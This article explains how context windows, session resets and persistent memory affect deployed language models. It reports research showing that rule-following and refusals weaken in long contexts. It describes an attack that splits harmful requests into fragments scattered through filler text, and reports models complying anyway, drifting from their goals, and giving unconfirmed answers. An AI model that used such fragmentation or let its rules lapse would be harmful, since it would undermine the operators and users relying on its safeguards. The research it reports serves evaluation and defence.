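# How memory limits, long contexts and session resets affect the safety of deployed language models

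## Where a language model keeps information

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. It produces whole answers by repeating the calculation, with each new piece added to the end. Companies have built chatbots, coding assistants and other products on these models, the best known of which in late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Even when people talk to these products for weeks, or leave them to work alone for hours, the underlying model mostly doesn't learn from the experience. It works from a limited stretch of text that other software supplies each time it runs. If a user set a rule an hour ago and the rule is no longer in that text, the model has no way to follow it.

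Memory limits affect safety because the instructions that restrict a model sit in the same limited text as everything else. Their effect can weaken as the text grows, and software can remove them when it shortens the text. Saving notes for later sessions partly solves this problem, but false or hostile notes also carry over.

A language model processes text in pieces called *tokens*. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words.

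### Five places for information

The *weights* are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They hold the model's grammar, general knowledge and habits, including refusing certain requests. The developer fixes the weights when training ends, so nothing a user types changes them, and all users of the same model share the same weights. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for that model, so later news can reach it only as text in a request.

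The other four places lie outside the network. Software looks after them, and engineers call that software the *harness*: the code that assembles the text for each call to the model, runs the tools the model asks for and manages stored notes. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, sort what an agent reads and writes into four stores. (An *agent* is a model that uses tools to act over many steps with little human input.)

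The first store is the working context, the text the model is currently processing. The *context window* is the maximum size of this context in tokens, including the model's own reply. The second store is the session history, a full transcript that the harness keeps outside the prompt. A *session* is one continuous conversation or agent run that uses a single working context. Users usually see the transcript on screen, so they can scroll up to a message that has already left the model's context.

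Persistent memory holds facts, preferences and procedures that the harness saves in one session and may load into another. The last store is the environment, which consists of the files, web accounts, databases and running programs that an agent acts on. Deleting a message from the context does not delete a file the agent has written or withdraw a request it has sent.

Persistent memory has no clear boundary. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) treat saved notes as only one kind of lasting state. Others include open commitments, permissions, login credentials, and the conditions that trigger an agent to act unprompted. A half-finished purchase, which few people would call a memory, can affect what an agent does next week.

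### One turn of a chat

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot. Its developer has written a 500-token *system message*, a block of instructions that goes at the top of every request and covers things like the product, tone and subjects to avoid. A customer types a 100-token question.

1. The harness joins the system message and the question into one text of 600 tokens and sends it to a server that runs the model.
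2. The model computes the next token, the server adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again until the answer is complete, here at 300 tokens.
3. The harness shows the answer and files the exchange in the transcript. The server moves on to other people's requests, and the weights are exactly as they were.
4. The customer asks a second question of 100 tokens. The harness now sends the system message, the first question, the first answer and the second question, 1,000 tokens in all.

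The third request is 1,400 tokens long, and by the fiftieth question the request has grown to 20,200 tokens. The fifty requests total 520,000 tokens, although the conversation is only 20,500 tokens long at the end.

A system that works this way is *stateless*, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Users experience continuity because the harness resends the history. The model has no separate record to check that history against, so if the harness leaves out a message, the model answers as though nobody had sent it. If the harness inserts an answer the model never gave, the model will generally carry on from it as its own.

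Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to the mid-2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's developer interface routinely removes this reasoning from earlier turns to save space, once any tool use it belongs to is over. When a user asks a third question, Claude can therefore see its first answer but not the reasoning behind it.

Statelessness makes one part of safety work easier. Ding and colleagues point out that if an agent resets after each task, its designer can reason about one task at a time and only has to ensure that the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. This is no longer enough once saved state can influence or authorize later actions.

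### What changes in an agent run

An agent's harness runs the same loop with less human input. The user states a task once, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls before a person writes again, and every call includes the accumulated text.

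Anthropic's *Explore the context window* contains a sample session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a user asks for a bug fix and then a follow-up. Before the user types anything, the context already holds about 7,850 tokens, including the system message, notes from earlier sessions and project instructions. The user's two typed requests come to 85 tokens. Four files the agent reads, plus the output of a search and a test run, take up 8,700 tokens, which is about 60% of everything added after startup and just under 40% of the total. The figures are illustrative and the session is short. In a longer run, the startup text stays roughly the same size while tool results pile up, so their share of the total should rise toward 60%.

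Much of the text in the model's context never appears on the user's screen. When the agent reads a file, the terminal shows only a one-line notice, and the file's 2,400 tokens go only to the model.

A harness can keep some material out of the main window. In the same sample session, the agent hands a research question to a subagent, which starts with a separate context, reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token answer. Design choices like this one make a large difference. Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements in which coding harnesses around the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in tokens used per solved task, and others in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. Published results for a model, including the failure rates that follow, are therefore results for that model in a particular harness.

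### Why windows are finite

Most current models relate tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then blends their values according to how well each key matches the query. Every token is compared with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

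The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when later ones arrive. The server can compute them once and hold them in fast memory, in what engineers call the *key-value cache*. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A head is one of several comparisons that run side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each list contains.

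Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024 and whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, according to Meta. It normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token, about three quarters of a word, therefore needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of cache, or about a third of a megabyte. Filling the model's window of 131,072 tokens takes about 43 gigabytes, compared with about 140 for the weights. With a window of a million tokens, the cache for one conversation would need about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. A server that handles many users needs a cache for each of them.

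Llama's 64 query heads share those 8 key-value heads, which makes the cache one-eighth the size it would be without sharing. Newer designs, such as Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 4 family, shrink the cache further by mixing layers that attend to all the preceding text with layers that attend only to nearby tokens, as the primer *Gemma 4* explains. The local layers need to store keys and values only for those nearby tokens, so the formula gives an upper limit on the cache size of such a model.

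Prices reflect the cost of long inputs. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens. At the doubled rate, a request with the largest permitted input costs about $18. Cached input costs a tenth as much, which makes it affordable to resend a long history at every step.

Caching means that a server keeps some data between calls, which doesn't quite fit the word "stateless". In principle the cache only saves work, because processing the same text again would give the same keys and values. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which this did not hold. Researchers abandoned one branch of a session and removed its text from the request, but the server still held the cached numbers. Across seven families of open-weight models, those numbers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all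 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly on servers that keep a session open after a step is aborted, and less on servers that reuse a cache only when the text matches exactly.

### Window sizes and run lengths in late 2026

The leading models have context windows of about one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, and EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that a cloud provider's catalog gives the same figure for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells a browser extension for chatbots, gives 1,048,576 tokens for the Gemini 4 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a maximum of 256,000 tokens for the open-weight Gemma 4 family.

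On December 2, the company Subquadratic announced a model with a larger context window, which holds four million tokens, in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The model uses a form of attention whose computation per token does not rise with context length.

Consumer apps often have a smaller context window than the model allows. Without a paid plan, the Gemini app offers 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what a developer gets. Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens through the developer interface but 500,000 in chats on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Two people using the same model can therefore reach the limit at very different points.

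Long agent tasks can produce more text than fits in one context window. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tasks that run for hours, such as rebuilding a command-line program from scratch or giving a small language model further training within a ten-hour limit. On the two benchmarks that include those tasks, a single run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. That is too much for the 200,000-token windows some models still have, but it would usually fit in a million-token window. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its output with its own notes. A task that long takes several windows, even with the largest that mainstream models offer. Accuracy also tends to fall as a window fills.

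### When the window fills or the task ends

A model has no built-in way to measure how full its context window is. Anthropic's harness gives some Claude models a running count, updated after each tool call, so that they can plan around the space left. Most harnesses also free up space before the window is full. Salle and colleagues put the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the window. If nothing frees up space, recent Claude models stop partway through a reply and return a code indicating that the window is full. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) mentions both this hard limit and a reason to act even earlier, because at some point the user is paying for context that no longer helps.

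Three things can then happen to the information in the window:

- Truncation or compaction: the harness cuts the oldest text, or replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes.
- Session reset: the harness starts again with an empty context, with or without notes from the previous session.
- Saving to memory: the harness, or the model by way of a tool, writes selected information to persistent memory, where a later session can load it.

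## Why accuracy falls as the context fills

A model can miss a fact that is still in its context. As the context grows, the model uses what is in it less reliably, a problem engineers call *context degradation* or *context rot*. The name "context rot" comes from Workaccount2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, whom the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted on June 18, 2025. The commenter wrote that quality drops fastest when the context contains many distractions and dead ends, and that even with good material, the decline became noticeable at around 100,000 tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5. *P6*, an annotated talk on the subject, credits the name to the software company Chroma, but Chroma's report came out almost four weeks after Willison's post.

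Context rot has several causes, and AI companies have made much more progress on some than on others.

### Attention dilution

The blend of values that an attention head computes is a weighted average. Each match between a query and a key gets a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Attention weights always add up to 1, so each extra token takes a little weight from the others. Suppose one token carries the fact the model needs, and it scores 8 points above n irrelevant tokens that all score the same. Its weight is e^8 / (e^8 + n), where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.75. With 100,000, it gets 0.03, and the other 97% goes to irrelevant tokens. Researchers call this *attention dilution*.

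*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that to keep half the attention weight, the relevant token's score must exceed those of n distractors by about ln(n). That lead is 6.9 points for 1,000 distractors, 11.5 for 100,000 and 13.8 for a million. The lead grows slowly, but ordinary training may not teach a model to produce it when useful facts are rare in long stretches of filler.

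This example describes a single idealized head. A real model has many heads in each of dozens of layers, irrelevant tokens don't all score the same, and some heads may give the right token a lead much larger than 8. Measurements still show a similar trend. *LaPA²* (2025) reports that as a model wrote more text, the share of attention on a fixed opening passage fell roughly in inverse proportion to the total length. A system message is also a fixed passage at the start of a growing text. A smaller share of attention is a reason to check whether the model follows the message less, but it doesn't prove that it does.

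Many models also put a lot of attention on a few tokens, often the first ones, whatever those tokens contain. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that if such a "sink" takes half the attention, the loss does more harm at a million tokens than at 4,000, because the remaining half is spread over far more text.

Designers can compensate by making the scores depend on length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one method, which multiplies every score by s × ln(N), where N is the length and s is a constant. If the relevant token led every other token by d points, its lead becomes s × d × ln(N), and its weight is N^(s×d) times that of each other token. When s × d equals 1, the relevant token keeps about half the total weight at any length.

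*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) gives results for this kind of scaling in a research model. At 64,000 tokens, the unmodified model found a single hidden fact in 1% of trials and the scaled model in 100%. When the text contained several similar entries, the score rose from 0% to 83%. On variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments through the text, it rose only from 0% to 21%. The unmodified model scored only 17% on that test at 16,000 tokens, so scaling removed the decline with length, but the model was still bad at tracking variables at every length.

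Another approach is to give irrelevant text no weight at all. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that sets the weights of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero. If k relevant tokens outscore the rest by a large enough margin, each keeps a weight of 1/k however long the text becomes. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tests a coarser version, in which the model's early layers score whole documents and only the 256 highest-scoring ones are passed to the later layers. The later layers cannot use a relevant document that the early layers ranked too low.

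### Position in the text

A fact's position in the context can affect accuracy as much as the amount of text around it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage to different places in the list and found that accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

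OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it saw no passages and had to rely on its training. When it saw 20 or 30 passages and the answer was in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

One possible cause is that these models process text from left to right, so they process the passages before they reach a question at the end. Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the material. This made models almost perfect at looking up random identifiers in a long list, but it barely changed the pattern on the Wikipedia questions. Models not trained to follow instructions also showed the U-shaped curve, so such training can't be the only cause.

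Position matters less in some later tests. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models, placed a fact at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. In another task, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word that contained a single odd word, such as "apples" among hundreds of "apple". They put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning. Position bias therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

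How a model encodes token positions also affects its accuracy. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts that encoding according to the question. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the adjustment raised accuracy on a hard retrieval test from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. With or without the adjustment, the model lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths, so the adjustment did little to reduce its sensitivity to length.

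### Different wording and similar distractors

The best-known long-context test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, the "haystack", and asks the model about that sentence. Models had nearly perfect scores on this test by 2025. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that shortcut. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to use the fact that Kiasma is in Helsinki. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

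Modarressi and colleagues define a model's *effective length* as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o had an effective length of 8,000 tokens and an advertised window of 128,000. Google advertised a window of two million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its effective length was 2,000. These numbers apply to one difficult kind of question, and an easier test would give longer effective lengths.

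Standing instructions, which stay in force until someone revokes them, tend to present this difficulty because they may share few words with the requests they apply to. For example, a rule against sharing drafts outside the company has little wording in common with a request to "send this to Maria". The model has to connect the two, and a high score on the ordinary needle test is weak evidence that it will.

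Chroma points out that 72.4% of NOLIMA's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as the ability to match text that is worded differently. In its own experiment, Chroma avoided this by writing eight needles for each question, some closer in meaning to the question than others. Models did well on short inputs even with the less similar needles, but accuracy fell faster with those needles as the text grew. Only the amount of filler changed, so the decline can't come from the question being too hard.

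Chroma also added *distractors*, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. When Anthropic's Claude models failed, they tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while OpenAI's GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A confident wrong answer is worse for an operator because nothing in the reply signals a problem.

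In the experiment closest to everyday use, Chroma asked models 306 questions about a user's past chats. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

Chroma sells software that retrieves short relevant passages for language models, so it benefits commercially if long contexts look unreliable. However, the company published the code for its tests, and NOLIMA had already found a similar decline. The models in both studies are more than a year old.

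### Length when the evidence is easy to find

In all these tests the model has to locate something. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests models that can already retrieve all the evidence. Their accuracy on math, question-answering and coding tasks still fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, at lengths well within the advertised windows. It fell even when the experimenters replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or masked it so that the model couldn't attend to it. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so dilution can't explain the decline in the masked tests.

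Chroma's copying task is consistent with it. Copying a list of repeated words involves almost no searching, yet all the models became less accurate as the list grew from 25 to 10,000 words. Some stopped too early, others kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and a few produced unrelated text. The output also takes up context, and in this task it grew with the input.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) concludes that finding the evidence is the main obstacle. It extends NOLIMA to texts of a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. Length may also reduce accuracy after a model has found the evidence, but failed retrieval could still cause more of the errors overall.

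### A model's own failed attempts

An agent's context fills with its own work, including the parts that went wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) studied this in four open-weight models, using hard questions from three benchmarks. Each question required many searches, and the models could take up to 100 turns. Their context windows held about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

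As searches grew longer, accuracy dropped sharply and the type of failure changed. Early failures were mostly confident wrong answers, but later the models increasingly gave up or gave an answer while noting in their reasoning that they hadn't confirmed it. This happened long before the context window was full. These two outcomes accounted for 58.2% of all GLM-4.7 runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5 runs on the BrowseComp benchmark.

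Harder questions lead to both longer searches and more failures, so the link between length and failure doesn't prove that length causes the failures. Xia and colleagues therefore ran each question five times and looked separately at questions the same model usually answered correctly. When a model failed on one of these questions, it still often gave up or offered an unconfirmed answer, so it was stopping early on a question it could solve.

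Another model then labeled each step of GLM-4.7's searches by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggling were generally more likely to end in one of these two ways. Longer runs were also more likely to do so than shorter runs with a similar amount of struggling. Both the amount of text and its content seem to matter.

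Telling the models to keep searching made almost no difference, with GLM-4.7's rate going from 58.2% to 57.8%. It worked better to have the harness delete old search results and keep only the latest three turns in full. This raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 42.0% and Qwen3.5's from 35.0% to 43.8%. Both models also made almost twice as many tool calls, and Xia and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to this extra searching.

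A second remedy filters the model's answers and leaves the context unchanged. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times, discarded the runs in which the model gave up or expressed doubt, and chose among the remaining answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on how they chose. The method needs access to the model's reasoning, which the companies behind the leading closed models usually encrypt, so the study left those models out.

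Newer closed models do much better on BrowseComp. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so at most 8.5% of its attempts can have failed because it gave up early. The comparison isn't exact, because Xia and colleagues used a sample of 100 questions and a different harness. They also studied only search, so it is less clear whether giving up early is common in other long tasks, such as software development.

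### Finding one fact and using many

A larger context window lets a model receive more text, but it doesn't determine how well the model uses that text. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared two models with longer-window versions of the same models and found nearly identical results on inputs that fit in both windows.

The same was true of leading models in early 2026. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists scores on MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains several very similar requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. With eight similar requests in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%, though both models accepted the full input. Gemini scored 84.9% between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, according to the coding-tool company CodingFleet, so the large drop in its accuracy came beyond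 256,000 tokens.

MRCR mainly tests whether a model can find the right item among similar ones. GraphWalks tests whether a model can use many facts together. Its input is a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names. In one task, the model lists a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. In the harder task, breadth-first search, the model starts from one node and follows the links outward step by step, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The GraphWalks scores here are F1 scores out of 100 and penalize both missing and wrong nodes.

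Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports GraphWalks results from the system card that accompanied Anthropic's new models (June 2026). The table lists them alongside the other scores for inputs of about a million tokens.

| Model | MRCR, eight items | GraphWalks, parents | GraphWalks, breadth-first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | – | – | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | – | – | AI Insight Log |
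| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 58.5 | 45.4 | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 83.3 | 68.1 | Agentpedia |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.5 | 79.4 | Agentpedia |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | – | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | – | – | OpenAI |

On this evidence, the best models now find facts in long contexts almost as accurately as in short ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and about a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.5% to 73.8% over the same ranges. Newer models don't always do better, though. CodingFleet reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% at a million tokens, less than half the score of Opus 4.6.

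Models have become better at using many facts at once, but a gap remains. On GraphWalks, Mythos 5 can list a node's parents almost perfectly at a million tokens, but its score on breadth-first search falls from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. Length itself may not explain the whole fall, because, as Chroma notes, a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger graph, which makes the problem harder. Someone who gives a model a million tokens of connected material will still face both effects.

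OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports no GraphWalks score, so the table can't show whether the model that is best at finding facts is also best at combining them. The AI platform Opper lists an independent score of 81% for Astra on long-context reasoning. That is a different test, but it also suggests that Astra is worse at reasoning over long material than at finding items in it.

Developers can avoid very long inputs by splitting documents and giving the model only the parts that seem relevant. *Lost in Decomposition* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on several kinds of dataset and found that they don't work well on every kind. Accuracy fell most on documents whose parts depend strongly on one another, because splitting separates a passage from the text that explains it. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring that dependence first and splitting only when it is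 weak. Developers may therefore have to give the model an entire contract if its exceptions refer back to earlier definitions.

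## How rules and refusals weaken in long sessions

The tests so far measured whether a model can find and use facts in a long context. Safety also depends on whether the model keeps following rules, and it can follow a rule less reliably even while the rule is still in its context. Habits from training, such as refusing to help with a crime, can weaken too.

At least four things can go wrong in a long session. As other text accumulates, the model can follow a standing instruction less often, an effect known as dilution. It can refuse more or less often for reasons unrelated to the request. It can carry out a harmful aim that nobody stated, because the aim only becomes clear once the model combines pieces from different parts of the context. Its character or goal can also drift, as each reply builds on the ones before.

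An operator who sees only a bad reply late in a session may not be able to tell whether a rule was diluted or the model pieced together a harmful aim without recognizing it. The fix depends on the cause. Restating the rule might counter dilution, but it would do little about a harmful aim the model failed to recognize.

### Instructions that lose their effect

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models followed eight formatting rules during a long task. In each trial, a scripted user asked the model to find out why a web application was failing. On the second turn, the model read a policy file containing the rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident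 report, and a program checked it against the eight rules.

Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. At turn 5, 73% of its reports obeyed the ban on bullet points. Only a third did so by turn 16, and a fifth by turn 25, while every report at every depth included the required incident number. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a session goes on but keep following requirements. If so, that is a problem for operators, because most security rules are prohibitions. Software that checks only for required markers would also find nothing wrong with these reports.

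Gamage's results for individual rules, which cover four models, support a narrower conclusion. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points. Mistral's model also began using forbidden code blocks, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports. Compliance by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell from 60% to 10% on bullet points and stayed at 90% or above on every other prohibition. But at every depth, Qwen left out one of the required markers in more than half of its reports. Nvidia's Nemotron showed no steady trend on bullet points, and Google's Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials.

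Many models have a strong tendency to use bullet points, especially in documents like incident reports. The strength of the tendency a rule opposes may therefore matter as much as whether the rule is a prohibition.

None of this needed a full window. The longest trials reached about 35,000 tokens, less than 4% of what the leading models accept.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution and tested this by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to the context. With the descriptions present, compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 dropped from 73% to 50% for Mistral's model and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Many real agents have similar text in their context because their harness loads a description of every connected tool.

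The subject of the added text seems to matter, as it did in Chroma's tests with distractors. In two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with bland monitoring tools of about the same length. If dilution depended only on the number of tokens, these would have reproduced the whole effect, but they reproduced 38% of it in Gemini and none in Llama. The original effects were small, though (12.7 and 7.3 percentage points), and Gamage didn't run this comparison on the models with the steep declines.

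Gamage can't rule out a rival explanation, that the pattern arises because models tend to copy their own earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number gives the model an example to follow in the next one. Obeying a ban leaves no such example, but a single violation leaves one that the model may copy. Gamage thinks copying explains only part of the pattern, and suggests testing this by replacing the model's past replies with flawless ones and checking whether it still breaks the rules. If copying is a large part of the problem, a harness that restates the rules should also remove or correct earlier violations.

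For now, Gamage recommends restating the rules before compliance falls to 50%, which happened after about seven turns for Qwen and ten or eleven for Mistral's model. The experiment didn't test such reminders, so the intervals are predictions. A 50% failure rate is also a very lenient threshold for a rule like "never reveal a password". The seven-turn figure comes from trials without the cloud tools. With them, Qwen broke the bullet-point rule in 90% of reports at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would have come too late.

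It isn't clear how far results about formatting apply to security. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points and a ban on disclosing server names have the same structure, but says a direct test is the next experiment. I expect some differences in either direction, because models don't generally list passwords, but a task can give them a reason to.

Models may also follow a system message more reliably than they followed the policy file in this experiment, because developers commonly train them to give system messages more weight than the files they read.

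### Refusals that rise in one model and fall in another

Models learn to refuse harmful requests in training, so refusal doesn't depend on a rule in the context. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse when the context is long. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, with simulated tools and includes harmless versions for comparison. They padded the context with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of other text.

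Padding the context raised one model's refusal rate and lowered another's. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens added. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer with it, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. Its abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes a drop by half. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

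GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean it became safer, because its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The fall in Grok's refusals is less alarming because at 200,000 tokens the model could no longer do the work, scoring zero even on harmless tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.1 better shows what could go wrong because it stayed fairly competent, losing only 10 percentage points on harmless tasks at the longest padding. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks. The change was small, but newer models handle long contexts far better than Grok 4 Fast did, so developers can't rely on poor performance to limit the harm when refusals weaken. To interpret a refusal rate at a given length, they also need the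 model's scores on harmful and harmless tasks at that length.

The type and position of the padding also mattered. For GPT-4.1-nano, passages from novels did the least damage and descriptions of other tasks did the most. Padding did more damage after the task description than before it. A real agent's context has both of the more damaging features, because the user states a task near the start and hours of other work follow. In this respect, random padding may understate the problem, although real sessions don't consist of random tokens.

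In a small share of cases, the model refused only after starting the harmful task, when it might already have gathered information or used a tool. A count of refusals does not separate these cases from immediate refusals.

### Harmful aims in scattered pieces

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognizes it as harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments. They scattered the fragments through the text of old books and asked the model, in neutral words, to describe the procedure that the inserted facts implied. For comparison, they hid the complete request in the same text.

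Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fully served the harmful aim. Partial help therefore counted as safe. The table shows the share of safe answers for seven of the 15 models. The two right-hand columns show averages across the three ways of splitting a request.

| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no filler | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
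|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Splitting the request into fragments reduced safety more than lengthening the text did. Even with no filler, the average fell from 100% for whole requests to 55% for fragments. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 13 points, almost all within the first 16,000 tokens. Filler made most models less safe, but Qwen3-Next became safer.

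To check whether the models understood what they were putting together, Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, reconstructed 95 to 100% of them. At 64,000 tokens it reconstructed every harmless request of the hardest type, but only 40% of its answers to the harmful ones were safe. Its unsafe answers were evidently not due to trouble reconstructing the requests.

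More reasoning led to safer answers. At 64,000 tokens, the larger GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. The smaller model's written reasoning suggests that more reasoning helps it recognize harm. At 16,000 tokens, it failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of its answers at the lowest setting and 13.0% at the highest. In another 10% of answers at the highest setting, it noted a problem but complied anyway. An operator who reduces reasoning to save money on long sessions may therefore make the model less safe.

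These attacks were deliberate, and each was contained in a single prompt. Attackers have more places to hide fragments in a long agent session, because the agent reads files, web pages and messages from many sources. A filter that checks each of those separately could let them all through.

### Drift and the weight of earlier replies

Drift is harder to define. A chatbot might begin as a homework helper and, hundreds of messages later, talk like a close friend who agrees with everything. An agent might begin with the user's goal and end up pursuing a different one it adopted along the way. In both cases the model builds on its own earlier replies, so small changes can add up.

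None of the three experiments above measures this. Random tokens and old novels contain no relationship for a model to continue, and Gamage's scripted user made the same requests whatever the model replied. A direct test would let a conversation develop, ask the model the same question at intervals, and compare the answers with those from a fresh session. Restoring the original instructions midway would help separate drift from dilution. If the answers still differed, the conversation itself would be the likely cause.

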